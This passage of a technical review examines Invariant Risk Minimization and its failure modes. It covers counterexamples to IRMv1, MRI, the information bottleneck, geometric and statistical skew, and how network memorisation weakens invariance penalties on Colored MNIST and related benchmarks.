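Kamath and colleagues first found the solutions numerically. Léon Bottou, one of the authors of the 2019 paper, then sent them a derivation by hand. Take a predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ and write $a = 1 - 2\alpha = 0.8$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The IRM penalty is zero when, in both environments,

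$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the null predictor and the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$. The other way is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.331.$$

Two further predictors therefore pass, and both use the colour. The one with the positive weight, $f_1$, has the lowest training loss of the four:

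| Predictor | Weights on digit and colour | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at test, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 and 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Invariant | 0.80 and 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| $f_1$ | 0.63 and 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Null | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The paper reports a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the ERM predictor it lists has a loss of 0.30.) The predictor $f_1$ gives the colour more weight than ERM does and has a higher test loss. As $\lambda$ grows, the IRMv1 solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to $f_1$, so a stronger penalty makes the result worse.

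$f_1$ passes because two kinds of error cancel. When both inputs are $+1$, it predicts 0.956, while the mean label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so it is slightly overconfident. When the digit is $+1$ and the colour $-1$, it predicts 0.294, while the mean labels are 0.385 and 0.500, so it is underconfident. The penalty averages error times output over all inputs, and in each environment the overconfidence exactly offsets the underconfidence. The original constraint applies to each output value separately, so it rules out $f_1$, because the mean labels at output 0.294 differ between environments (0.385 and 0.500). This failure therefore comes from the approximation in IRMv1.

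Adding more environments of the same kind would not rule out $f_1$. The gradient is a linear function of $\beta_e$, and a linear function that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so $f_1$ passes for every value of $\beta_e$. The invariant predictor has a lower training loss than $f_1$ only when the average $\beta_e$ exceeds about 0.29.

The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, which means $\alpha$ below 0.146 or above 0.854. The original Colored MNIST, the standard test for IRM, has $\alpha = 0.25$, so it has no extra solutions. The counterexample needs a digit that is more reliable than in Colored MNIST. Under logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same behaviour for $\alpha$ below 0.077. If the digit were perfectly reliable, the invariant predictor would have zero loss, which is lower than the loss of $f_1$.

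In this example, the lack of invariance also harms only the confidence of the predictions. ERM, the invariant predictor and $f_1$ all give the digit more weight than the colour, so they make the same yes-or-no predictions and are right 90% of the time even at test. Huh and Baidya therefore warn that accuracy alone is a poor check on invariance, and recommend comparing losses as well.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on coloured digits with these noise levels, in 100 runs with random settings. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had clearly lower test losses than ERM. With the new noise levels, it lost this advantage but did not do worse than ERM, although the theory for exact solutions predicts that it would. The failure was easier to see in a network that processed digit and colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

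Sampling error can make the scalar test select the null predictor instead of the invariant one. With training environments $(0.25, 0.1)$, $(0.25, 0.2)$ and $(0.25, 0.3)$, the test selects the invariant predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers slightly, as sampling would, to $(0.245, 0.105)$, $(0.255, 0.195)$ and $(0.251, 0.302)$, it selected the null predictor. The three ellipses always meet at zero, but they meet at the invariant predictor only if $\alpha$ is exactly the same in all environments. The IRMv1 solution hardly changed with a moderate $\lambda$, but jumped to the null predictor with a very large $\lambda$.

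In this case the null predictor is the best solution of the exact problem, so the optimiser is not at fault. The mistake is to demand exact invariance from noisy samples. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring only that the classifier come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best one in each environment, but they had no practical way to implement this. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 becomes more likely to select a predictor that relies on spurious features when it has fewer samples, and that its penalty can be close to zero while its predictions are not invariant.

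### Comparing outputs given the label

Huh and Baidya trace these failures to the way IRM makes environments agree. Let $o$ be the predictor's output and $\sigma(o)$ the mean label it implies, which under squared loss is $o$ itself. The original constraint requires $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid o] = \sigma(o)$ in each environment, with the same right-hand side everywhere. The scalar test keeps only an average of this condition,

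$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_e[o\,\sigma(o)],$$

and here the right-hand side can change from one environment to the next. Each environment can satisfy its own equation without agreeing with the others.

They conclude that no meaningful invariance remains when the classifier is limited to a restricted class of functions. This conclusion is too strong for the two-bit problem. If we also require $\mathbb{E}_e[(o - Y)\,o^3] = 0$, the errors of $f_1$ no longer cancel, and only the null and invariant predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ still pass. A somewhat richer test can therefore be enough when the outputs take few values, but a network's outputs can take very many.

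Huh and Baidya propose *MRI* (for "mirror reflected IRM"), which reverses the conditional expectation and requires the mean output for each label, $\mathbb{E}_e[o \mid Y]$, to be the same in all environments. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$ be the same. In the two-bit problem this quantity is $a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2$, and because $b_e$ differs between the environments, the constraint holds only if $w_2 = 0$. The predictors that pass form a line from the null predictor through the invariant one. Training can lower the risk along this line while still satisfying the constraint, so it no longer gets stuck at the null predictor. Huh and Baidya proved that, for linear predictors, MRI-v1 removes all spurious features if there are enough sufficiently varied environments.

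In the experiments, MRI-v1 never collapsed to the null predictor. With the augmented Lagrangian method, it reached 86% accuracy on the wave images in both training and test, the same as ERM on data with an uninformative spurious feature. Its test accuracy was about the same as IRMv1's, but its test loss was lower, at 0.64 versus 0.69 on the original Colored MNIST and 0.29 versus 0.47 on the variant.

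To do this, MRI needs a stronger assumption, that the labels and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. The linear example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ violates it, since the variance of both the cause and the label changes between environments. In that example $\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \sigma^2(w_1 + 2w_2)$, so MRI-v1 requires $w_1 = -2w_2$. Every predictor of this form is uncorrelated with the label, and the best of them is the null predictor. MRI-v1 would therefore exclude the predictor that IRM was designed to find.

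MRI also does not solve the problem of perfect fits. Under squared loss a perfect fit has $o = Y$, so the mean output for each label is the label itself in every environment, whatever features the predictor uses. On two collections of natural photographs, VLCS and Terra Incognita, neither MRI-v1 nor IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM. Huh and Baidya suggest that the environments there overlap too little for either method to work.

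### Different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Little overlap between environments is also the setting of a counterexample by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model each example has a label $Y = \pm 1$ and two groups of features. The invariant features are Gaussian around $Y\mu_c$, with the same $\mu_c$ in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features are Gaussian around $Y\mu_e$, and $\mu_e$ changes with the environment. The input is any invertible mixture of the two groups. Their Theorem 6.1 uses the following predictor:

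1. Around the centres of the spurious features in each training environment, draw balls large enough to contain nearly all the training data.
2. For inputs inside the balls, let the representation keep the invariant features and set the spurious ones to zero.
3. For inputs outside the balls, let it keep both groups.
4. On top of this representation, use the classifier that ERM would choose for both groups.

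This predictor equals the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them. In the cow example, such a network would classify by the animal's shape as long as the landscape looked like one from the training countries, but on an unfamiliar beach its output would also depend on the landscape.

High dimension makes the construction effective. If each spurious feature has variance 1, most samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from their centre. For balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_e}$ with $\epsilon > 1$, the share of training data outside is at most

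$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\, (\epsilon - 1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, the radius is about 14 and the share is below four in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of this share, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features and their means.

If the centre of a test environment is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ from every training centre, the predictor agrees with ERM on all but a fraction $q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$ of the test inputs, where $E$ is the number of training environments. With three environments and $\delta = 3$, the distance is about 44 and the fraction is 0.014%. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough at test, and the training environments were similar enough for one ERM classifier to suit them all, the predictor is wrong on more than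 97% of the inputs.

The scalar approximation doesn't cause this failure, because Rosenfeld and colleagues penalise the gradient with respect to all the classifier's weights. The penalty is small rather than zero, so an infinite $\lambda$ would still exclude the predictor. But if the training data lay entirely inside the balls, the predictor would satisfy even the original constraint exactly. The weakness is therefore in the constraint itself, which applies only to inputs that occur in training. A flexible representation can behave differently on other inputs. A linear representation can't, which is why enough environments rule out spurious features in the linear version of the model. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and similar methods.

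Kamath and colleagues object that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They cite Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, who argue that IRM can have an advantage over ERM only if the environments overlap substantially. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already argued that ERM should do as well as IRM if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments. But environments can overlap in their inputs without covering that space. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in training and only their frequencies change at test, yet ERM did far worse than IRM.

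The theorem also shows only that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM in this regime" would require training to find such predictors. In the example with 100 spurious features, this predictor differs from the invariant one on fewer than four training inputs in a million. A training sample of ordinary size would probably contain none of these inputs, so which one training finds would depend on how the network generalises to inputs it has never seen.

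## Does the constraint add anything when the labels can be predicted without error?

With unlimited data from each training environment, a network could no longer reach zero loss by memorising exceptions, because it would have to be right on practically every input that can occur. IRM and ERM would still have the same solutions whenever a perfect fit exists. Whether this matters depends on which features allow a perfect fit.

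### One example in three versions

Take pictures that have a shape and a colour, with labels 0 and 1. The shape is the invariant feature and the colour is the spurious one. In training, red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0, but at test the colour is right in only 10% of cases. Among pictures with the same label, colour and shape are independent. There are two training environments, and the reliability of the features differs between the versions:

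| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | None | None | 25% |
| Shape right in training | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Colour right in training | 90% and 80% | 100% and 100% | 80% and 90% |
| ERM's answers follow | Shape | Shape, colour or a mixture | Colour |
| IRM's answers follow | Shape | Shape, colour or a mixture | Shape |
| Test accuracy, ERM | 100% | 10% to 100% | 10% |
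| Test accuracy, IRM | 100% | 10% to 100% | 75% |

In version A, the colour predicts the wrong label for one picture in ten in the first environment and one in five in the second. A predictor with zero loss must label these pictures correctly too, which it can only do by using the shape. ERM on the pooled data therefore learns to use the shape, as it would on either environment alone, so the constraint has nothing left to exclude.

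Version B has no pictures with the wrong colour, so shape and colour always agree in training. The label and both features are coded as $\pm 1$, and a predictor adds the two features with weights $w_s$ for shape and $w_c$ for colour. Under squared loss, every predictor with $w_s + w_c = 1$ has zero loss in both environments, so it solves both ERM and IRM. Its squared error at test is $3.6\,w_c^2$, which is 0 for shape alone and 3.6 for colour alone. Adding more environments of the same kind would not narrow the choice, but adding one with a few wrong colours would, because version B would then become version A.

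Version C is Colored MNIST, where no predictor fits perfectly and ERM predicts from colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that when a picture's shape indicates 1 and its colour indicates 0, the label is 1 in 25% of cases in the training environment with the more reliable colour, 43% in the other and 96% at test. The best prediction from both features therefore differs between the training environments, as does the best prediction from colour alone. The constraint excludes both, which leaves shape. IRM's accuracy is 10 points lower than ERM's in training and 65 points higher at test.

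The constraint thus has an effect when the invariant predictor makes mistakes. Shape predicts every label correctly in versions A and B, but in version C it mispredicts some, and colour helps to predict those.

How much the constraint changes depends on how noisy the labels are. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, analyses ERM with two features like these, using logistic loss and a penalty on the squared weights, and finds that the classifier's answers follow the colour alone once the colour is right more often than the shape in training. With 10% label noise instead of 25%, the shape would be right 90% of the time and the colour 85% on average, so ERM's answers would follow the shape. The constraint would then correct only the confidence of ERM's predictions, as in the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues.

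A classifier that follows the colour can do better in a new environment than an invariant predictor. In one of Li's simulations, the shape predicted the label correctly in 77.5% of cases and the colour in 90% of the training cases. ERM learned to follow the colour. This gives an error rate of 65% in a test environment where the colour is correct 35% of the time, but 15% where it is correct 85% of the time. Following the shape gives an error rate of 22.5% in both, so an invariant predictor would do worse in the second environment.

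### Zero training error as an aim

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the realizable case in a dialogue at the end of their paper between two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma. Eric argues that ERM is especially useful in this case. The optimal invariant predictor has zero error in every environment, so zero error in the training environments is a sensible aim. Achieving it may lead to a rule that is optimal on all the inputs that the training environments cover. But he adds that this would require data from many environments.

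His argument requires training data that contain the combinations of features on which the candidate predictors disagree. More environments make such combinations more likely to occur, but the number of environments is only a rough guide, because one is enough in version A and no number is enough in version B. The argument also requires zero error on the population, not just on a sample.

If several predictors fit perfectly, the training procedure determines which one is chosen. Irma points out that the usual procedures tend to select the solution with the smallest capacity, and that spurious features, such as a large green texture, are often simpler to detect than the real object, such as a cow. In version B, these procedures would tend to select a predictor that uses colour if colour is the simpler feature.

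Eric believes most supervised learning is close to the realizable case, because people label pictures from what they see in them and projects often use several annotators to make the labels nearly deterministic. Irma replies that this would explain why ERM does so well in practice. She also gives a counterexample in which the input is an X-ray image and the label is the patient's biopsy result. That label doesn't come from the image, so its relation to the image may change between environments.

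### Covariate shift

The constraint can matter only if the invariant predictor makes mistakes, but mistakes alone are not sufficient. Suppose we keep the 25% label noise of version C but let the colour depend on the shape instead of the noisy label. If colour matches shape in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, it predicts the label correctly in 70% and 65% of cases. But once the shape is known, the colour carries no information about which labels are wrong, so ERM gains nothing by using it.

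Environments whose labels can be predicted without error are an example of *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but the relation of the full input to the label does not. A representation that keeps the whole input then satisfies the constraint, and the best predictor on the pooled data is also the best one in each environment. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved that ERM and IRM both converge to this predictor if every environment covers the whole input space.

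They also compared how much data the two methods need. Their result is for squared loss and a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors that includes the best one. Let $L$ bound the loss and $L'$ its gradient with respect to the scalar classifier, and let $\epsilon$ be the slack that their version of IRM allows in the average squared gradient. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest risk with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have more samples than

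$$\text{ERM: } \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}, \qquad \text{IRM: } \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}.$$

With a million candidates, $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = \epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 14,000 samples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM. The last term does not grow with the number of candidates, so the paper concludes that the two methods need similar amounts of data when there are many candidates. But the term grows as the slack shrinks, and at $\epsilon = 0.01$ it is about 590,000. The formulas also give only sufficient sample sizes, so they can't prove that either method needs more data than the other.

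If the spurious feature is instead an effect of the label, as in version C, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the invariant predictor when there are enough suitably varied environments.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested both cases with coloured digits. For the first they kept the labels clean and selected pictures so that colour matched the label in 90% and 80% of training cases, which is version A with real images. The second was the original Colored MNIST. Average test errors over ten runs, in per cent, were:

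| Training images | Clean labels, ERM | Clean labels, IRM | 25% label noise, ERM | 25% label noise, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| 5,000 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 74.7 | 60.4 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 69.9 | 49.6 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 72.0 | 32.8 |

With clean labels, both methods improve as the data grow, and neither is better at every size. With noisy labels, ERM's error stays at about 70% or more, while IRM's falls to 33%, although IRM has no clear advantage below 10,000 images. The first row shows that ERM can still do badly in version A. With 1,000 clean images, it was wrong almost half the time at test, which suggests that it relied heavily on colour even though the digit determines the label.

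### Fully and partially informative features

Whether the constraint can help therefore depends on what the rest of the input adds to the invariant features. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call invariant features $\Phi^*(X)$ *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known, in any environment:

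$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e).$$

If the rest of the input adds something in at least one environment, the features are *partially informative*. The shape is fully informative in versions A and B and in the noisy example where colour depends on shape. It is partially informative in version C. The paper argues that most datasets with human labels have fully informative features. Blurred pictures would be an exception, because annotators may rely on the background to label them.

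When the features are fully informative, whether ERM and IRM succeed depends on *support overlap*. The support of a feature is the set of values it can take, and overlap means that the values at test also occur in training, possibly at different frequencies. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues studied linear classification in which a gap in the invariant features separates the two classes. In this setting, both methods succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious features at test lies within the training support, but both can fail if the spurious features take new values.

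A classifier for version A with weights of 1 on shape and 0.5 on colour shows why. With both features coded as $\pm 1$, the shape always determines the sign of the score, so the classifier makes no errors in training. If the loss counts only right and wrong answers, the classifier also satisfies the constraint, and even infinitely many environments with the same two colour values would not rule it out. But if a test picture has a shape that indicates $+1$ and a much stronger green, with value $-3$, its score is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and it gets the wrong label. In version B, both colours and both shapes occur in training, but two of their four combinations do not, so it isn't enough for each feature to overlap separately.

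If the invariant features can take values not seen in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success. Several boundaries fit through the gap between the classes, and new examples may fall where these boundaries give different labels. Linear regression is easier because the data determine a slope that also holds outside the training range. IRM can therefore find the invariant linear regression without any overlap between training and test values, if it has enough suitably varied environments.

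### The information bottleneck

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add an *information bottleneck* to exclude spurious features that bring no benefit. Among the predictors that fit well and satisfy the constraint, it selects the one that keeps the least information about the input, measured by entropy. In the first environment of version A, a representation with both features has an entropy of 1.02 (in natural units), while shape alone and colour alone each have 0.69. Colour alone makes errors, so the bottleneck selects shape.

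It does not solve version B, because shape and colour are identical in training and keeping either or both gives the same entropy, 0.69. The paper's theorem for fully informative features excludes this case by assuming that the spurious features contain their own noise.

The bottleneck can also favour the wrong feature when the invariant features are only partially informative. In one of the paper's examples, the label depends on whether two random bits are equal, apart from some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better in training. The two invariant bits have twice the entropy of the spurious one, so the bottleneck discards them. The invariance constraint excludes the spurious bit because that bit's reliability changes between environments. One rarely knows whether the invariant features are fully or only partially informative, so the paper recommends using the bottleneck and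 the invariance constraint together.

In practice entropy is hard to optimise, so the method penalises the variance of the network's output instead. The paper reports these test accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Invariant features | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, clean labels | Fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, original | Partially informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
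| Terra Incognita photographs | Assumed fully informative | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO photographs | Assumed fully informative | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In the Colored MNIST rows, the bottleneck helps when labels are clean and the IRM penalty helps when they are noisy, as the theory predicts. ERM with a bottleneck gets 50.2% on the original task, but this is no better than guessing between two classes. ERM's 60.3% with clean labels is far below the 92% it reached with 60,000 images in the 2020 experiments, so the two clean-label tests were probably not equally hard.

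The recommendation to combine both penalties has weaker support. On the photographs, ERM with a bottleneck did better than the combination. On simulated linear data with fully informative features and three environments, adding the bottleneck to IRM reduced its error from 45% to zero. With six environments, the error fell only from 46% to 43%, while ERM with a bottleneck had 2% error. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues suggest that better tuning of the two penalties would help.

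### Why ERM can use the colour when the shape is perfect

ERM is certain to find the shape in version A only if it has unlimited data and minimises the loss exactly. Real training has a finite sample and stops after a finite time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that either limit can make a linear classifier rely on a spurious feature. They deliberately chose easy tasks. The invariant features determine the label and have the same distribution everywhere, and the spurious feature takes only two values in training.

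*Geometric skew* comes from the finite sample. Suppose each animal's shape gives a number that is positive for cows, negative for camels, and close to zero when the animal is hard to recognise. The background is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Among the many training pictures with the usual background, the smallest absolute shape value is 0.2. Only a few pictures have the misleading background, so they include no animals that hard to recognise, and their smallest absolute shape value is 1.

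A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 5 to give every picture a margin of at least 1. Weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background also give this margin, and the length of that weight vector is 1.8. The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives this margin, so it uses the background. It makes no errors in training, but it gives a hard cow with a shape value of 0.2 on sand a score of $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$ and labels it a camel.

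Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on this effect. Let $r$ be the length of the weights that shape alone needs for the pictures with misleading backgrounds, divided by the length it needs for all pictures. The weight $w_c$ that the maximum-margin classifier puts on the background then satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

In the example, $r = 0.2$, so the bounds are 0.11 and 4. If $r$ is below 1/16, the weight exceeds 0.5, and reversing the background is enough to misclassify any picture with a margin of 1. If $r = 1$, the upper bound is zero.

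The theorem requires $r$ to be small when misleading backgrounds are rare. In experiments with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the required length did grow with the number of examples. Nagarajan and colleagues do not explain this growth but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. If so, the skew should fade with unlimited data, because hard cows would eventually appear on both backgrounds.

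*Statistical skew* comes from stopping after a finite time, and it occurs even with unlimited data. In version A, with features coded as $\pm 1$, the maximum-margin classifier ignores colour, and gradient descent converges to it. But the convergence is very slow. Let $p$ be the share of training pictures in which the colour is right. Under the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves much like logistic loss at large margins $m$, training in continuous time from zero weights gives

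$$w_s + w_c = \log(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_s - w_c = \log\big(1 + 2(1-p)t\big).$$

With $p = 0.85$, the colour weight is 35% of the shape weight at time $t = 10$, 13% at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 6% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. The first updates increase both weights because both features agree with most labels. Later the loss and its gradient become tiny, so the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight falls extremely slowly.

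In this example, the colour never changes the prediction as long as it takes only its two training values, because the shape always outweighs it. Li proves that this also holds for logistic loss with a penalty on the squared weights. If the shape is always right and the colour is usually right, the colour gets a positive weight, but always a smaller one than the shape. An unusually strong colour at test time can still reverse the prediction. The variance penalty from the bottleneck method reduces this risk by speeding up convergence. In a calculation with $p = 0.9$, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues found that the variance penalty brought the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight down to 0.001, while the ratio under plain ERM was still at least 0.09 after the same training time.

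To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image in a dataset, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they don't change the maximum-margin classifier. Yet on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the duplicated data lost more accuracy than those trained on the balanced data when the spurious feature changed at test time.

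## What happens when a large network memorises noisy training data?

The invariance constraint can rule out predictors that use colour when it is applied to the full population of Colored MNIST, whose labels are noisy. But training computes the loss and the penalty on a sample, and a large enough network can fit that sample completely, including its noisy labels.

Consider a network that labels new pictures by their colour but has memorised every training picture whose colour misleads. If all its outputs are $+5$ or $-5$, the logistic loss gives these values:

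| | Training sample, either environment | New pictures, colour right 80% of the time | New pictures, colour right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.007 | 1.007 | 0.507 |
| IRM penalty | 0.001 | 0.934 | 0.218 |

V-REx penalises the variance of the two risks, which is zero on the training sample and 0.062 on new pictures. Either penalty would reveal the reliance on colour if it were computed on new pictures, but both are almost zero on the training sample.

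### The penalty during ordinary training

Lin and colleagues, who proved that memorisation satisfies the constraint, looked for this pattern in real networks. They trained three-layer fully connected networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and measured the V-REx variance penalty throughout training, without adding it to the objective. The training sets had 10,000 or 20,000 images, and the hidden layers had between 64 and 1,024 units.

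They measured the reliance on colour with a *non-invariant indicator*. For each test image, they recorded the network's prediction, changed the colour from red to green or from green to red, and recorded the prediction again. The indicator is the share of images whose prediction changes. If $d_i$ is the digit in image $i$, $c_i$ its colour and $\bar c_i$ the other colour, this is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(d_i, c_i) \neq f(d_i, \bar c_i)\big].$$

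A network that uses only the digit scores 0%, and one that uses only the colour scores 100%. The formula contains no labels, so label noise in the test data does not affect the score. But it counts only changed answers, so a network that uses colour only to adjust its confidence would also score 0%.

The penalty and the indicator were both low at first, because an untrained network has not learned to use colour, and both rose quickly as the network learned to. The indicator then fell somewhat, as the network also learned the shapes of the digits, and levelled off at 60–70%. The penalty went to zero as the network began to memorise the training images, sooner in wider networks and with less data. When Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with the IRM penalty, that penalty also went to zero, and the indicator stayed at 70–80%.

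ERM does not penalise the use of colour, so these runs can't show what happens when the penalty is part of the objective. Lin and colleagues also trained with IRMv1, V-REx and InvRat. All three penalties again fell to zero, and 20–40% of test predictions still changed with the colour. The indicator ended well below its level under ERM, so the penalties had some effect. Their fall to zero is less informative here than under ERM, because training now minimises them directly.

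### Less data and wider networks

If memorisation weakens the penalty, IRM should do worse with fewer training images, which are easier to memorise. Lin and colleagues tested this with a network of width 390 on random subsets of Colored MNIST. The *oracle* in the table is a network trained by ERM on images without the spurious feature. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training images | Oracle | ERM | IRMv1 | InvRat | V-REx |
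|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 72.5 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | 71.6 | 11.0 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 30,000 | 70.2 | 11.1 | 63.5 | 61.1 | 66.9 |
| 20,000 | 69.5 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 15,000 | 68.1 | 16.2 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| 10,000 | 67.0 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 34.3 | 43.2 |
| 5,000 | 64.2 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 32.6 |

When the training set shrinks from 50,000 to 5,000 images, IRMv1's accuracy falls by 41 points and the oracle's by only 8. The smaller sample therefore still contains enough information to learn the digits, but IRMv1 ends up only 5 points above ERM.

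These accuracies also allow a rough check on the indicator. Suppose a share $q$ of the test predictions follows the colour, which is right 10% of the time, and the rest are right as often as the oracle's. With 10,000 images, the accuracy is $0.10\,q + 0.67\,(1 - q)$, which gives a $q$ of 86% for ERM and between 42% and 57% for the three penalties. With 20,000 images, $q$ is between 10% and 21% for the penalties. The published range of 20–40% for the penalties lies between these estimates, but the published 60–70% for ERM looks low, perhaps because the runs differed in width or length.

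Sampling error is another possible reason for the decline. Lin and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with two invariant and two spurious inputs, which is too small a model to memorise hundreds of noisy values. When they reduced the sample from 5,000 to 500 examples, the test error of IRMv1 rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while the oracle's stayed near 1 and ERM's near 28. Sampling error alone can therefore weaken the penalty a great deal, since small samples give poor estimates of how the environments differ. Reducing the sample on Colored MNIST increases both sampling error and memorisation, so the table can't show how much each contributes.

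Changing the network's width while keeping the data fixed is a cleaner test. With 10,000 images, the accuracy of V-REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the width grew from 64 to 1,024. Sampling error can't explain this, because the sample size was the same. The number of weights alone doesn't explain it either. The images have 3,072 input values, so even the narrowest network has almost 200,000 weights in its first layer, about 20 for each training image. Width probably matters because it affects how quickly and closely a network fits the sample in a fixed number of steps.

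Few of these networks are likely to have reached the perfect fit the theory assumes. With 10,000 images and the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights), IRMv1 classified 86% of its training images correctly. Without weight decay, it fitted them more closely but did worse on the test images. So the IRMv1 penalty can become much less useful well before the network has memorised all its training data.

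### Deeper image networks

Two of the same researchers had already compared networks of different depth. Lin, Lian and Zhang (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization on Deep Models*, used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers. Each image joined a CIFAR-10 photograph, which was the invariant feature, to a handwritten digit, which was the spurious one. A tenth of the labels were wrong. The digit agreed with the label in 99.9% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, and in 10% at test. A second version added environments with 95% and 90% agreement. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

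| Method | Two environments, ResNet-18 | Two environments, ResNet-50 | Four environments, ResNet-18 | Four environments, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 39.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| V-REx | 52.5 | 51.1 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| InvRat, version EB | 77.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 36.8 |
| InvRat, version EC | 75.8 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 |

With two environments, IRMv1 lost most of its advantage in the deeper network, although its results there varied widely (standard deviation 12.5 points). With four environments, its accuracy hardly changed with depth. Version EC of InvRat did better in the deeper network in both cases, even though a perfect fit makes InvRat's penalty vanish too. Either the deeper network did not fit its training data closely, or training found an invariant predictor among those that fit. The results table published with the code lists only test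 accuracies, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

In their 2022 paper, Lin and colleagues used ResNet-18 on almost the same task, with 70% agreement instead of 80% in the second environment. They report 39.5% for ERM, as before, but only 51.3% for IRMv1 and 52.3% for InvRat. A larger difference between the environments should make the spurious feature easier to detect, so the drop probably comes from the training set-up. The three penalties did better on pictures of objects with coloured backgrounds, reaching between 71% and 74%, compared with 50% for ERM and 85% for the oracle.

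### Natural language inference

Independent evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov moved in three stages from an artificial problem to real data.

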